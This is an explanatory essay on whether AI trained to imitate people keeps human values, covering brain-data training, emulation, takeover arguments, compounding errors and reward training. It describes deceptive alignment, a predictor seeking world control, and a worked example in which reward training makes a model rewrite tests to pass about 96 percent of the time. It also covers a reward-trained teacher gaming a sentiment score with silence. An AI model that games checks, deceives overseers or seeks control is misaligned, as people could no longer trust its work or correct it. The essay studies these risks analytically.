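θ is the seed network's settings, f(x; θ) is the network's activity when it sees picture x, bᵢ(x) is the recorded activity of person i, and a sets the size of the training step. In the simplest case, the network has one setting, which equals its activity. Suppose the recorded activity is 2 in one person and 4 in another. The best seed is 3. With a = 0.25, one training step moves it to 2.5 for the first person and 3.5 for the second, which cuts the squared difference between the network's activity and the person's from 1 to 0.25 in both cases. In a large network, the seed could hold the processing people have in common, and a little training could supply the differences.

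Gwern also suggests using brain responses as a reward signal for things people find hard to label, such as moral judgements or feelings of fairness. The hope is that brain activity contains information about how someone reached a decision as well as what they decided. Mineault and colleagues compare this to marking a student's working and not just the final answer.

Donoso argues along similar lines. Everything people deliberately do starts in the brain, but much of what happens there never shows in what they do. While someone chooses a word, brain activity may also reflect the alternatives they considered and how confident they were. Donoso proposes to add such signals to the reinforcement learning that developers already use after pretraining. The model would learn to maximise the average of

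r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r is a score based on people's ratings. B measures activity in parts of the brain that respond to value, and α sets how much B counts. The last term keeps the model's behaviour π close to its earlier behaviour π₀.

Suppose raters give one answer 0.8 and another 0.7, while the brain signals are 0.1 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, and ignoring the last term, the totals are 0.85 and 0.95, so training now favours the second answer. Perhaps the ratings missed something that people cared about. But the brain signal may instead reflect a craving that the person would rather not have, so the question of which responses are mistakes applies to brain signals too. Donoso's paper is theoretical and includes no experiment that could answer it.

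### What experiments with brain data have found

According to Donoso, most existing experiments concern sight, hearing, or signals of reward and error. In "brain-tuning", researchers adjust a trained model so that its internal activity better matches brain activity recorded from people doing something natural, such as listening to a story. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which brain-tuning made three families of speech models rely less on simple features of sound and do better on tasks that depend on meaning. The neuroscientist Mariya Toneva reports in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that brain-tuned models can also predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories.

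Toneva is careful about interpreting a match between a model and brain activity. Models trained only on written text predicted activity in brain regions that process the sound of speech, because long words usually have more sounds as well as more letters. When the researchers removed the models' information about word length, the match disappeared. They noticed the problem because scientists already understand the hearing regions fairly well. A match in regions that handle moral judgement would be much harder to check.

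In *Centaur*, an earlier version of their paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a game. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training had included no brain data. This is some evidence that learning to predict choices can make a network more brain-like, and that Centaur learned more than shortcuts. It doesn't show which features the network and the brain had in common.

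*Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes the most direct attempt to teach a model about values from brain scans. The researchers used fMRI scans, which track blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity, from an earlier study in which people read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions in them were. They trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of each scenario. They also trained the models on a standard set of questions about everyday morality, and compared them with models trained only on those questions. They carried out 450 training runs in total.

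| Model | Average accuracy with scans | Average accuracy without scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| BERT large | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| RoBERTa large | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 56.6% | 64.1% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. Only one model did better on average with the scans, and its gain was well within the spread between runs. That spread ranged from 7 to 24 percentage points across the table. Training on the scans also didn't reliably make the models' internal activity more like the brain's.

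This is a weak negative result. The models were tiny by current standards, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little brain data. fMRI is also slow, with one measurement about every two seconds in this dataset, so it is hard to tell which words in a scenario caused which response. A positive result would not have shown much about values either, because the questions tested whether a model could predict moral judgements, and a model can do that without having the values behind them.

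More data would help, but Mineault and colleagues doubt that it is worth collecting brain data for information that behaviour provides more easily. In the studies they surveyed, the best recordings from electrodes in the brain let people send about 13 bits per second, and fMRI about 7, compared with about 39 for ordinary speech. These rates measure how quickly someone can get a message out, so they are weak evidence of how well a recording reveals motives. Still, they suggest researchers should save brain recordings for what people can't or won't express.

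### Do recordings reach the drives?

If Steven Byrnes is right, human drives come from circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. Donoso compares five ways of recording brain activity, and four of them reach only or mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These four include EEG, which uses scalp electrodes and is the cheapest and most portable of the five. Only fMRI covers the whole brain. But each fMRI measurement blends hundreds of thousands of neurons, while the hypothalamus is about the size of an almond and contains neighbouring groups of cells that serve different drives.

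Donoso's list of promising regions for measuring value consists of areas such as the ventral striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex, which respond to rewards, prices and confidence. It doesn't include the hypothalamus or brainstem. Recordings from the listed areas could show what a person has come to value, but they would reveal less about the circuits that made those things valuable.

Electrodes can record single neurons, including some deep in the brain, but surgeons choose where to put them for medical reasons, such as treating epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. A recording of 1,000 neurons would also cover only about one in 86 million of the brain's neurons. Researchers can do more with animals, and Mineault and colleagues mention work that traces social needs to particular parts of the mouse brain. But mouse studies can't show whether human kindness depends on similar circuits.

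A person's reward signals also change from hour to hour. Water is very rewarding to someone who is thirsty, but much less so after a few glasses. A scan of Maria taken after a large dinner might suggest that she doesn't like cake. Mineault and colleagues add that rewards change over a lifetime. A network that matched one set of recordings would therefore capture what Maria valued under the conditions of the scan.

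Matching someone's brain activity need not copy the way they learn. Gwern hopes the seed network will capture a general human algorithm, but its loss only compares responses to pictures, so a network could match every response and still learn from new experiences in a completely different way. In the MAML version, the seed adapts to each person by the usual method for training neural networks, and the loss doesn't push that method to resemble how a brain changes.

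Recording a brain while it learns might capture values better. A young songbird memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises it. Certain dopamine-releasing neurons fire in a burst when a note comes out better than expected, and their activity dips when it comes out worse. Researchers can therefore observe how a standard learned from another bird feeds into much older reward circuits. Something similar may happen when a child takes on the values of an admired adult, but nobody has recorded that process in comparable detail.

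Researchers also can't easily infer what feedback shaped the brain from a model that matches brain activity well. Mineault and colleagues describe two language models, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. The two were equally good at predicting the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts, who presumably did not learn English by translating from German. Scores for how well vision models match the brain have also barely changed for six years, even as the models improved in other ways. For now, brain data seems more likely to improve how a network represents what people have already learned than to give it the process by which they learned it.

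### Emulating a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would go further than recordings by copying a person's entire brain into a computer, in enough detail for the copy to think and act as that person would. It would avoid the problem in Maria's table more completely than any recording could, because it would copy the mechanisms that produce her choices and not just the choices. The copy would include her drives, and if it also reproduced how the connections between her neurons change with experience, it would keep learning as she does.

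Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. As of 2024, according to Mineault and colleagues, researchers could record nearly all the neurons in only two animals, a tiny worm and the zebrafish, and they had no complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain. A wiring diagram would not be enough, since it leaves out much of the chemistry that makes connections stronger or weaker. Gwern thinks that networks trained to imitate brains could reach human-level intelligence long before emulation does, because the networks don't need to copy every detail of the brain. But the details they leave out might matter for values.

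Someone would also have to choose whose brain to copy. Mineault and colleagues point out that people wage wars and favour their own groups, and that choosing even someone as admired as Gandhi would raise hard questions. They also note that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy given different experiences might not stay much like the original. An emulated Maria would still eat cake in the evening, and if asked whether she regretted it, she would answer no more reliably than the original Maria.

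## Would an imitator keep human values in new situations and over long periods?

Unlike an emulation of Maria's brain, a network that imitates her recorded choices might part ways with her in a new situation.

Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, still considers imitation the easiest way to build an AI with a person's values. Any AI that served Maria well would need a detailed model of what she wants. It would also need to care about what she wants, which Wyeth thinks is surprisingly hard to arrange. An imitator doesn't need this added separately, because it acts by running its model of Maria, and that model pursues her goals the way she does.

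This works only if the model keeps acting as Maria would in new situations and over long periods. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth suspects that very large networks trained to imitate people would not keep this up by default, but thinks better training methods could fix the problem.

### Would a good imitator do what no human has done?

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction needs a very careful argument.

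One reader objected that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so we can't learn from the data what people would do with it, and some people surely would take it. That seems right, so a faithful copy of a randomly chosen person would not be safe with unlimited power. But the second half of the argument still holds, because even most tyrants want people left to rule.

Cohen and Hutter also defend a much weaker claim than Wyeth's, since an imitator could become cruel or indifferent in unfamiliar situations and still leave humanity alive.

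An imitator will face at least one situation that no person has faced, which is being an imitator. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Cohen proposed recording households of people as they worked at a computer and training a system to act as they did. Another participant in the discussion suggested that if someone asked this system about its childhood, it might invent memories, later realise they were false, and panic. Cohen replied that we should ask what the real people would do if they saw the same evidence, and that well-adjusted people would not respond by killing everyone. But someone who learned that their whole past was invented might well change their mind about what matters, and there are no recordings of anyone going through this.

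### A planner with a simpler goal

David Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a good imitator of people will probably learn to plan but won't plan exactly as people do. For example, people look only a limited distance ahead and stop wanting more of most things once they have enough. A network might learn to plan without those limits, perhaps because that is simpler. Such a planner could be dangerous even with a harmless goal, since more power and resources help with almost any goal.

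Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule this out. Suppose unlimited planning is so much simpler than human-like planning that a learner initially gives it odds of 2^100 to 1. Suppose also that human-like planning gives, on average, twice as much probability to each thing the person actually does. After 100 recorded actions, the two explanations would be equally likely, and after 200, the odds would be 2^100 to 1 in favour of human-like planning.

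Cohen and Hutter add that even careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success. A network could in principle learn human-like planning for most situations and unlimited planning for a few, but that would be a complicated explanation of the whole dataset, so it would lose the advantage of simplicity.

Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure it was decisive. He imagined a neural network that learns through sudden insights and refines them later. It might learn to plan before it learns human limits, and would be dangerous in between. That seems a serious problem only if developers let a half-trained network act in the world, because during ordinary imitation training it only makes predictions, which the developers score.

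The reply works less well against smaller errors. Cohen grants that a human-like planner with a slightly wrong goal could fit the data for a long time. He thinks this is tolerable because total indifference to human life would be an extreme error, and human-like planners are lazy and have common sense. He may be right that smaller errors wouldn't lead to extinction, but a slightly wrong goal is still a failure to keep human values, and it would show up in unfamiliar situations.

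### A goal-directed part inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the danger might come from a part of the predictor rather than from the person it imitates. In 2008 he suggested that very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. The part that makes these decisions would have the goal of predicting accurately, and it could pursue that goal better if it first gained control of the world's resources.

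Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think its decisions affect the world, because it has only seen them affect a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. It may know a great deal about Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But to take over, it would also need a theory of how its decisions change a particular computer on Earth and how that computer changes everything else. This theory would be more complicated without improving its predictions. A computation that made the hardware misbehave could give the part some evidence that it affects the outside world, but engineers build computers to prevent this, and the part would have no reason to try it.

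This argument is convincing for a system that only predicts, but less so for one that acts. An imitator that sends emails also reads the replies, and if developers train it on those exchanges, knowing how its own choices affect the world starts to help it predict. Cohen and Hutter could still point out that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which gives that part of the imitator little reason to make long-term plans.

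Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person choosing means to an end must itself be able to choose means to an end, and that this planning might identify controlling humans as the best means. Cohen and Hutter answer that being able to plan does not give a system a motive to act. A planning routine must be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. It might work out how to get computers manufactured by typing emails, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails, and the predictor uses the plan only to work out what a person would type next.

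A deployed imitator may actually send those emails. It would then be carrying out the plan it expects the person to make, so the danger depends on whether it has predicted the person correctly.

The most worrying possibility is probably deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. An agent inside the network, like the AI that secretly wants digits of pi, would imitate people well during training so that training did not change it, and pursue its own goal later. Hubinger and colleagues discussed agents trained by reward, but many people apply the idea to imitators too.

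Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove such an agent. The network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the hidden agent only has to approve that part's answer, which takes no ability. Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler, or put its part of the network to better use. They admit that this depends on how the network is built, and that the effect of training is harder to predict if the agent and the imitating part share the same parameters. Even then, they expect abilities that don't help with imitation to fade, much as a network that recognises both pictures and music would get worse at recognising music if training continued only on pictures.

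This reply is weaker than the others because it relies on a guess about how training reshapes large networks, and Cohen and Hutter say it isn't conclusive. Wyeth is less confident about these networks and takes seriously Yudkowsky's point that predicting someone is harder than being them. Wyeth proposes making prediction easier. If the imitator were given recordings of Maria's brain from just before she acted, it would have less need for a powerful reasoner of its own. Developers would then supply recordings from longer and longer before she acted, so that the network had to reproduce her thinking instead of reading off a decision she had already made.

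Cohen and Hutter also answer two stranger objections. Paul Christiano suggested, in an argument he considers only possibly correct, that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are supplying its data and plan to insert a false prediction at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose the data come directly from a world like ours. Gwern imagined a language model that models itself as a character in a story about an AI takeover and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author would not know how to take over the real world, so a good imitation of one would not know either. That limits the harm but doesn't remove it, since the character could still do damage with ordinary human skills.

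### How small errors add up

An imitator can drift away from human behaviour even if it contains no hidden agent. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices in a row, with an error rate of one in 1,000 in situations that the person it imitates would normally reach. A mistake may lead to a situation the person would never have reached. The training data doesn't cover that situation, so another mistake becomes more likely.

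*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes two classic limits on how much an imitator's mistakes can build up, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. One is for plain copying. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations and T the number of steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that a mistake has happened by step t is at most εt, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most about εT²/2, which is of order εT².

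The total can fall to order εT if the imitator practises and the person keeps telling it what they would have done in the situations it gets into. The training data then covers the results of its own mistakes. With ε = 0.001, the limits are:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying, order εT² | 10 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes |
| With interactive correction, order εT | 0.1 mistakes | 1 mistake |

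A limit of 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps is no guarantee. In the worst case just described, the true average would be lower, about 368, partly because about 37 percent of runs would contain no mistake.

Interactive correction achieves the lower limit only if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that a single mistake does little harm if the person takes over afterwards. This is usually true of a clumsy remark but may not be true of a betrayed secret.

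In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that plain copying can often do better than εT² when the model is trained with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. This loss is summed over each recorded run, so a model that is slightly wrong at every step has a higher loss on every run. Training therefore limits the chance that the model departs from the person anywhere in a run. If that chance is 0.001, a run of 1,000 steps contains at most one mistake on average, even if everything after a departure is wrong. To keep the same average number of mistakes per run when runs become ten times longer, developers need about ten times as many recordings, whereas the older analysis implied a hundred times as many.

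The result requires the model to use the same network settings at every step and to be able to represent the person's behaviour exactly. It also requires the person to always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues tested imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After adjusting for the larger rewards available in longer runs, they found that the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. In simplified experiments with text, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear-cut.

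People don't meet the last condition, since the same person may return one wallet and keep the next. Foster and colleagues prove that when people's choices vary like this, the larger shortfall is sometimes unavoidable, but that it shrinks again if mistakes are recoverable. A great deal therefore depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected. It also helps if the recordings include people who went wrong and recovered, because someone who watched Maria only on her best days would not learn how she apologises.

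### Asking when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator that asks the person it imitates for help. It starts with a large set of models of how the person might behave, and gives more weight to those that predict the person's choices well. At each step, it considers all the models that still have a reasonable amount of weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

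Suppose two plausible models of someone who has found a wallet disagree:

| | Hand it in | Keep it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| The imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If one of the imitator's models of the person is correct, the imitator will never do something on its own more often than the person would, so it will never do anything the person would never do. It also asks the person in the cases that matter most for values. If its models made different predictions about whether Maria would take the drug against her craving for cake, an ordinary imitator would act on its best guess, while this one would probably ask her.

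Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the person for help less and less often over time, and that events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. Earlier guarantees applied to tasks that restart after each attempt, whereas this one covers a single run that never restarts. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants for a travel agency with three demanding clients, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,300 client requests, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

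The proven limits are far looser than that performance. If the half-million models start with equal weight, the formula for unlikely events gives an upper limit below 1 only for events that the person would cause less than once in 10^N lives, where N is more than 10^19. The formula therefore puts no useful limit on the probability of any ordinary disaster.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge their main assumption, that the set includes a correct model of the person from the start. No realistic set will contain an exact model of a human being. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. The full method also needs too much computation to run on a modern network. Still, the basic idea of acting only where all plausible models of a person agree seems sound, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, apply it to agents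 that also learn from reward.

### Can an imitator learn as a person does?

Over a long enough period, a person changes. They might switch careers, lose their faith or start caring about animals. But according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), most current AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout their existence. By default, a language model remembers nothing from one conversation in the next.

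Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation can copy a person at one moment but not how that person learns. He thinks a language model could imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics the model already knows. But it could not imitate how Joe changes over that month, at least not well enough to follow him into a field nobody had written about.

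Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. After each game, it adjusted its network's weights, the numbers that training changes. Suppose developers stop AlphaZero at a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They show a second network the full record of how AlphaZero rose from 0 to 2500, then freeze the second network's weights. Byrnes is confident that the second network could not continue the process and reach 3500. A player rated 2500 can expect to score only about 0.3 percent against one rated 3500. To improve that much, the network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning process would arrive at is to run it.

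Wyeth agrees that current methods would fail, but expects future ones to succeed if they can play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed. On this view, developers would first need a good general method of continual learning that is flexible enough to include the way humans learn. They would then adjust the method by training it on records of people until it learned as people do. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle, but thinks the space of possible learning methods is far too large to search this way in practice. He thinks anything that learns as people do would have to come from studying the brain.

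The dispute matters because an imitator's values could diverge from a person's whether it stops learning or learns in some other way. An imitator that can't learn keeps the values that the person it copies had when the recordings ended. A copy of a decent person from 1800 would still have that person's views on slavery and women's rights, while the real person might have changed them. If developers add some other kind of learning, the imitator can change, but it is no longer imitating how a person would change. In Byrnes's example, a system that copies Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts and then keeps learning from its score would soon stop being kind to them.

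Wyeth's version avoids this problem if it works, but Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from the original person unless it keeps studying them. It is also unclear what it would mean to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long.

Some researchers report that networks can already learn to learn by imitation, because a network trained on the record of another system's progress then improves at tasks of its own. Byrnes thinks these results are misleading. In a study that one reader cited against him, the imitator improved faster than its teacher, but its training data probably included the teacher's later, better play. The reader conceded this but maintained that other experiments show real learning on unfamiliar tasks. Byrnes suggests ending the recording before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the imitator gets better than the teacher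 was in the recording.

Success at long tasks doesn't necessarily show that a model can learn new things. Byrnes estimates that a model may have read as much code as a person could read in 100 years without sleep, so it may finish a large programming job without learning anything new. He proposes a harder test, in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then give the model textbooks on the subject and unlimited space for notes, and ask it questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because a network has a fixed number of layers to make sense of each new token, and its ideas about eigenvectors would have to build on ideas about matrices that it had also only just encountered.

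One critic replied that the notes get around this limit, because a model can work out one idea, write it down in a form that suits it, and start from there at the next step. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook pages, which the model has to understand afresh each time. This answer seems to dismiss the notes too quickly, since a good explanation can make an idea much easier to grasp, and a model could learn which explanations work best for it. Experiments are needed to test whether notes get around the limit, and the result might well be different for a field with two new ideas than for one with fifty.

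Even if a current agent clearly succeeded, its ability to learn might not come from imitation, because developers have also trained these agents by reward. A base model with frozen weights would be a cleaner test. To test values as well as skills, researchers would have to follow a person and an imitator of that person through the same months in an unfamiliar setting, perhaps a new job, and compare how they treated their colleagues at the end.

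## What does training by reward do to values learned by imitation?

Few people use an AI trained only by imitation. Developers train the assistants and agents that companies sell first to imitate, through corrections on human text, and then by reward, using scores for the systems' own answers. Some scores come from people's ratings, and others from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

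### The price of departing from the imitator

A model that only chased reward could drift into answers that no person would give. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the imitator they started with. Training then looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where y ∼ π

Here y is an answer to a request, r(y) is its reward, π₀ gives the imitator's probabilities, and π gives the probabilities after reward training. The number β is how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective applies whether the reward comes from human ratings or automatic checks, though developers' algorithms only approximate it.

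The best π has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the total. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

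Suppose someone asks a model to fix a program, but the task is impossible. The model can earn a reward of 1 only by rewriting the tests so that they pass, and everything else earns 0. Perhaps one programmer in 1,000 would cheat like this, and the imitator has learned that rate. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the weight of cheating by e^10, or about 22,026:

(0.001 × 22,026) / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.957

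The trained model cheats about 96 percent of the time. This takes 6.4 nats of divergence, which cost 0.64 units of reward, but it raises the average reward from 0.001 to 0.957. The result depends heavily on β and on how rare the action was to begin with:

| How often the imitator cheats | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
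| Once in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the imitator as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, much of what the model learned from people survives, because two answers with the same reward keep the same relative probability. If the reward depends only on whether the code works, and the imitator was three times as likely to explain its code politely as rudely, the trained model will be too. An answer that had zero probability under the imitator still has zero probability after training by reward.

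In theory, reward training selects among things people might do, and human habits survive wherever they don't affect the reward. But people sometimes cheat, and a reward for passing tests reinforces cheating as much as it reinforces skilled work.

### What a person would never do but their imitator might

The penalty measures distance from the imitator, which only approximates a person. Suppose Maria would never read a colleague's private messages. Records of her behaviour can't establish that with certainty, so a network trained on them gives the action a small probability, which reward training can then multiply. Cohen and colleagues show that even if an imitator is very close to Maria, and a model stays as close as you like to the imitator, the model can still have an infinite KL divergence from Maria, because it sometimes does something she never does.

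They also prove that if a situation has never come up before and has a short description, some way of behaving earns nearly the maximum reward there while staying within a fixed divergence from an ideal imitator. This is because the ideal imitator has to give some weight to the theory that Maria behaves as usual until the new situation arises and then does whatever earns the most reward. That theory needs only a little more code than the theory that she always behaves as usual, and no past data can count against it.

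The limit on divergence doesn't depend on how trustworthy Maria is. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple situations that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much driving their developers record.

The theorem is about a perfect predictor that no computer could run, so the paper also includes an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. One copy wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and another copy, trained by reward, wrote the teacher's. The teacher received more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The teacher had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, instead of a penalty for each nat.

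With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained teacher to always do something the imitator would do once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The trained teacher was therefore probably closer to the imitator than to real people.

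Most of the divergence from the imitator came at the start. Once the teacher had been silent a few times, the imitator predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. Longer conversations therefore did not reduce the proportion of empty replies, and with 20 nats they increased it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time.

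The experiment shows that a fairly strict penalty can allow behaviour that almost no person would show, as long as the behaviour is simple. A silent teacher does little harm, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the full problem. They propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks for help when plausible models of a person disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

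### How much of a model comes from imitation?

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, even though developers now use a lot of computing power on reward training. In pretraining, the model learns from every token what it should have predicted. In reward training, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether it passed or failed. That is at most one bit of information, and about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes 1 percent of the time. Byrnes suggests that reward training could use half of the computing power and still supply only 0.01 percent of the information.

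Byrnes also points out that people can still read most of the notes that models write while they reason. Reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on whether the notes make sense to people. If this training had transformed the models, he would expect their notes to look much stranger. One reader replied that a mathematician can have a new insight without words and still write it down in ordinary language, so readable notes are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model. Byrnes answered that he was only ruling out a total transformation.

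Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a reward-trained model could solve a problem, the imitation-trained model it started from could usually solve it too, if given up to about 1,000 tries. But Liu and colleagues reported the same year that long reward training led to solutions the original model never found. Byrnes thinks reward training could produce this result just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already take. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, so no one will ever see it succeed. If reward training raises the rate to 95 percent per step, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time, without learning any new kind of step. Both studies used open models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about how much today's largest reward-training runs add.

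Byrnes thinks the way models misbehave reflects the balance between imitation and reward in their training. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he believes had no reward training, misbehaved in a recognisably human way. Newer models more often misbehave by pursuing a goal ruthlessly. He considers it a bad sign that reward training has already caused such problems even though it contributes so little of what models know.

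Some of his readers objected that bits are a poor measure of importance. Pretraining teaches a model facts that don't affect its safety, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a change of goals might take very little information. Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goal-like patterns as well as facts. A base model continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once a model can use tools, such predictions become actions. The objection still seems right, because in the example of the impossible task, a factor of 22,026, or about 14 bits, turned a model that almost never cheated into one that nearly always did. Byrnes accepts that he can't work out from first principles how quickly reward training dilutes a model's niceness.

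### Would learning from outcomes wash out imitated values?

Byrnes expects the dilution to become nearly complete in any AI that makes discoveries on its own for long enough. He imagines sealing millions of AI systems inside a simulated world for thousands of years. People have done something comparable since 30,000 BC, inventing writing, science and industry without anyone giving them the answers. To match this, the systems would have to keep changing their own weights. They would also have to test new ideas against results, because errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. Byrnes thinks such a test amounts to an objective. As the systems learned this way, less and less of their behaviour would come from human text.

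Byrnes also expects the objective to make the models ruthless, because reinforcement learning favours any means to a high score. A penalty for lying, for instance, punishes only the lies that are caught. He doubts that language models could ever make open-ended progress of this kind, so his argument is about what would happen if they did.

To illustrate the dilution, suppose each round of learning replaces 5 percent of whatever shapes a system's behaviour. The share that came from people would fall below half after 14 rounds and below 1 percent after 90. One reader suggested that developers could keep training the system's character throughout. If a tenth of the new material in every round taught human values, the human share would level off at about 10 percent instead of falling towards zero. That might be plenty if it determined the system's goals rather than only its manners.

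The same reader argued that existing values can steer later learning. People choose projects that fit their values, and they often notice when success has meant losing something they care about. An AI that starts out honest might likewise reject a dishonest method even if it worked.

Byrnes answered that character training works because models stay close to human text, where people who describe themselves as honest usually then act honestly. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, training a model to describe itself as honest would make it lie. The further a model moves from its pretraining, the less reason developers have to expect such training to work. They could use a separate, unchanging AI as a judge, but with strong training the model would learn to fool the judge, and weak training might not restrain the model.

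Byrnes thinks people stay kind while learning from consequences because their innate social drives keep working all their lives, so their kindness doesn't depend on a fading memory of early lessons. The dilution argument therefore applies most strongly to a system whose reward has nothing to do with how it treats people. Developers can add a reward for treating people well, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write one that a very capable system would not exploit.

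### Narrow training can change a whole character

Real networks use the same weights for every request, so training a model on computer code can change its answers to other questions, even though the formula for π treats each request separately. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a safe assistant to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts bad behaviour as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the answer fall outside the subject of the training and the behaviour does not simply reflect a loss of ability.

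In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on several narrow sets of bad examples, including risky financial advice, and tested them on up to 1,414 everyday questions. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow examples, the more harmful its other answers became. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the bad advice equally well but stayed good elsewhere. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some.

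One explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that a network may more easily become a generally careless or malicious character than one who is malicious only about money. The retrained models also kept traces of pretraining. Across questions, their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the original pretrained model, so the earlier scores account for roughly 9 percent of the variation.

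In these experiments, models learned by imitating bad examples, not from reward. The results show how easily a small amount of later training can change a model's character, but not that rewarding success in a narrow task would do the same. A single misalignment rate can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

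### What survives later training

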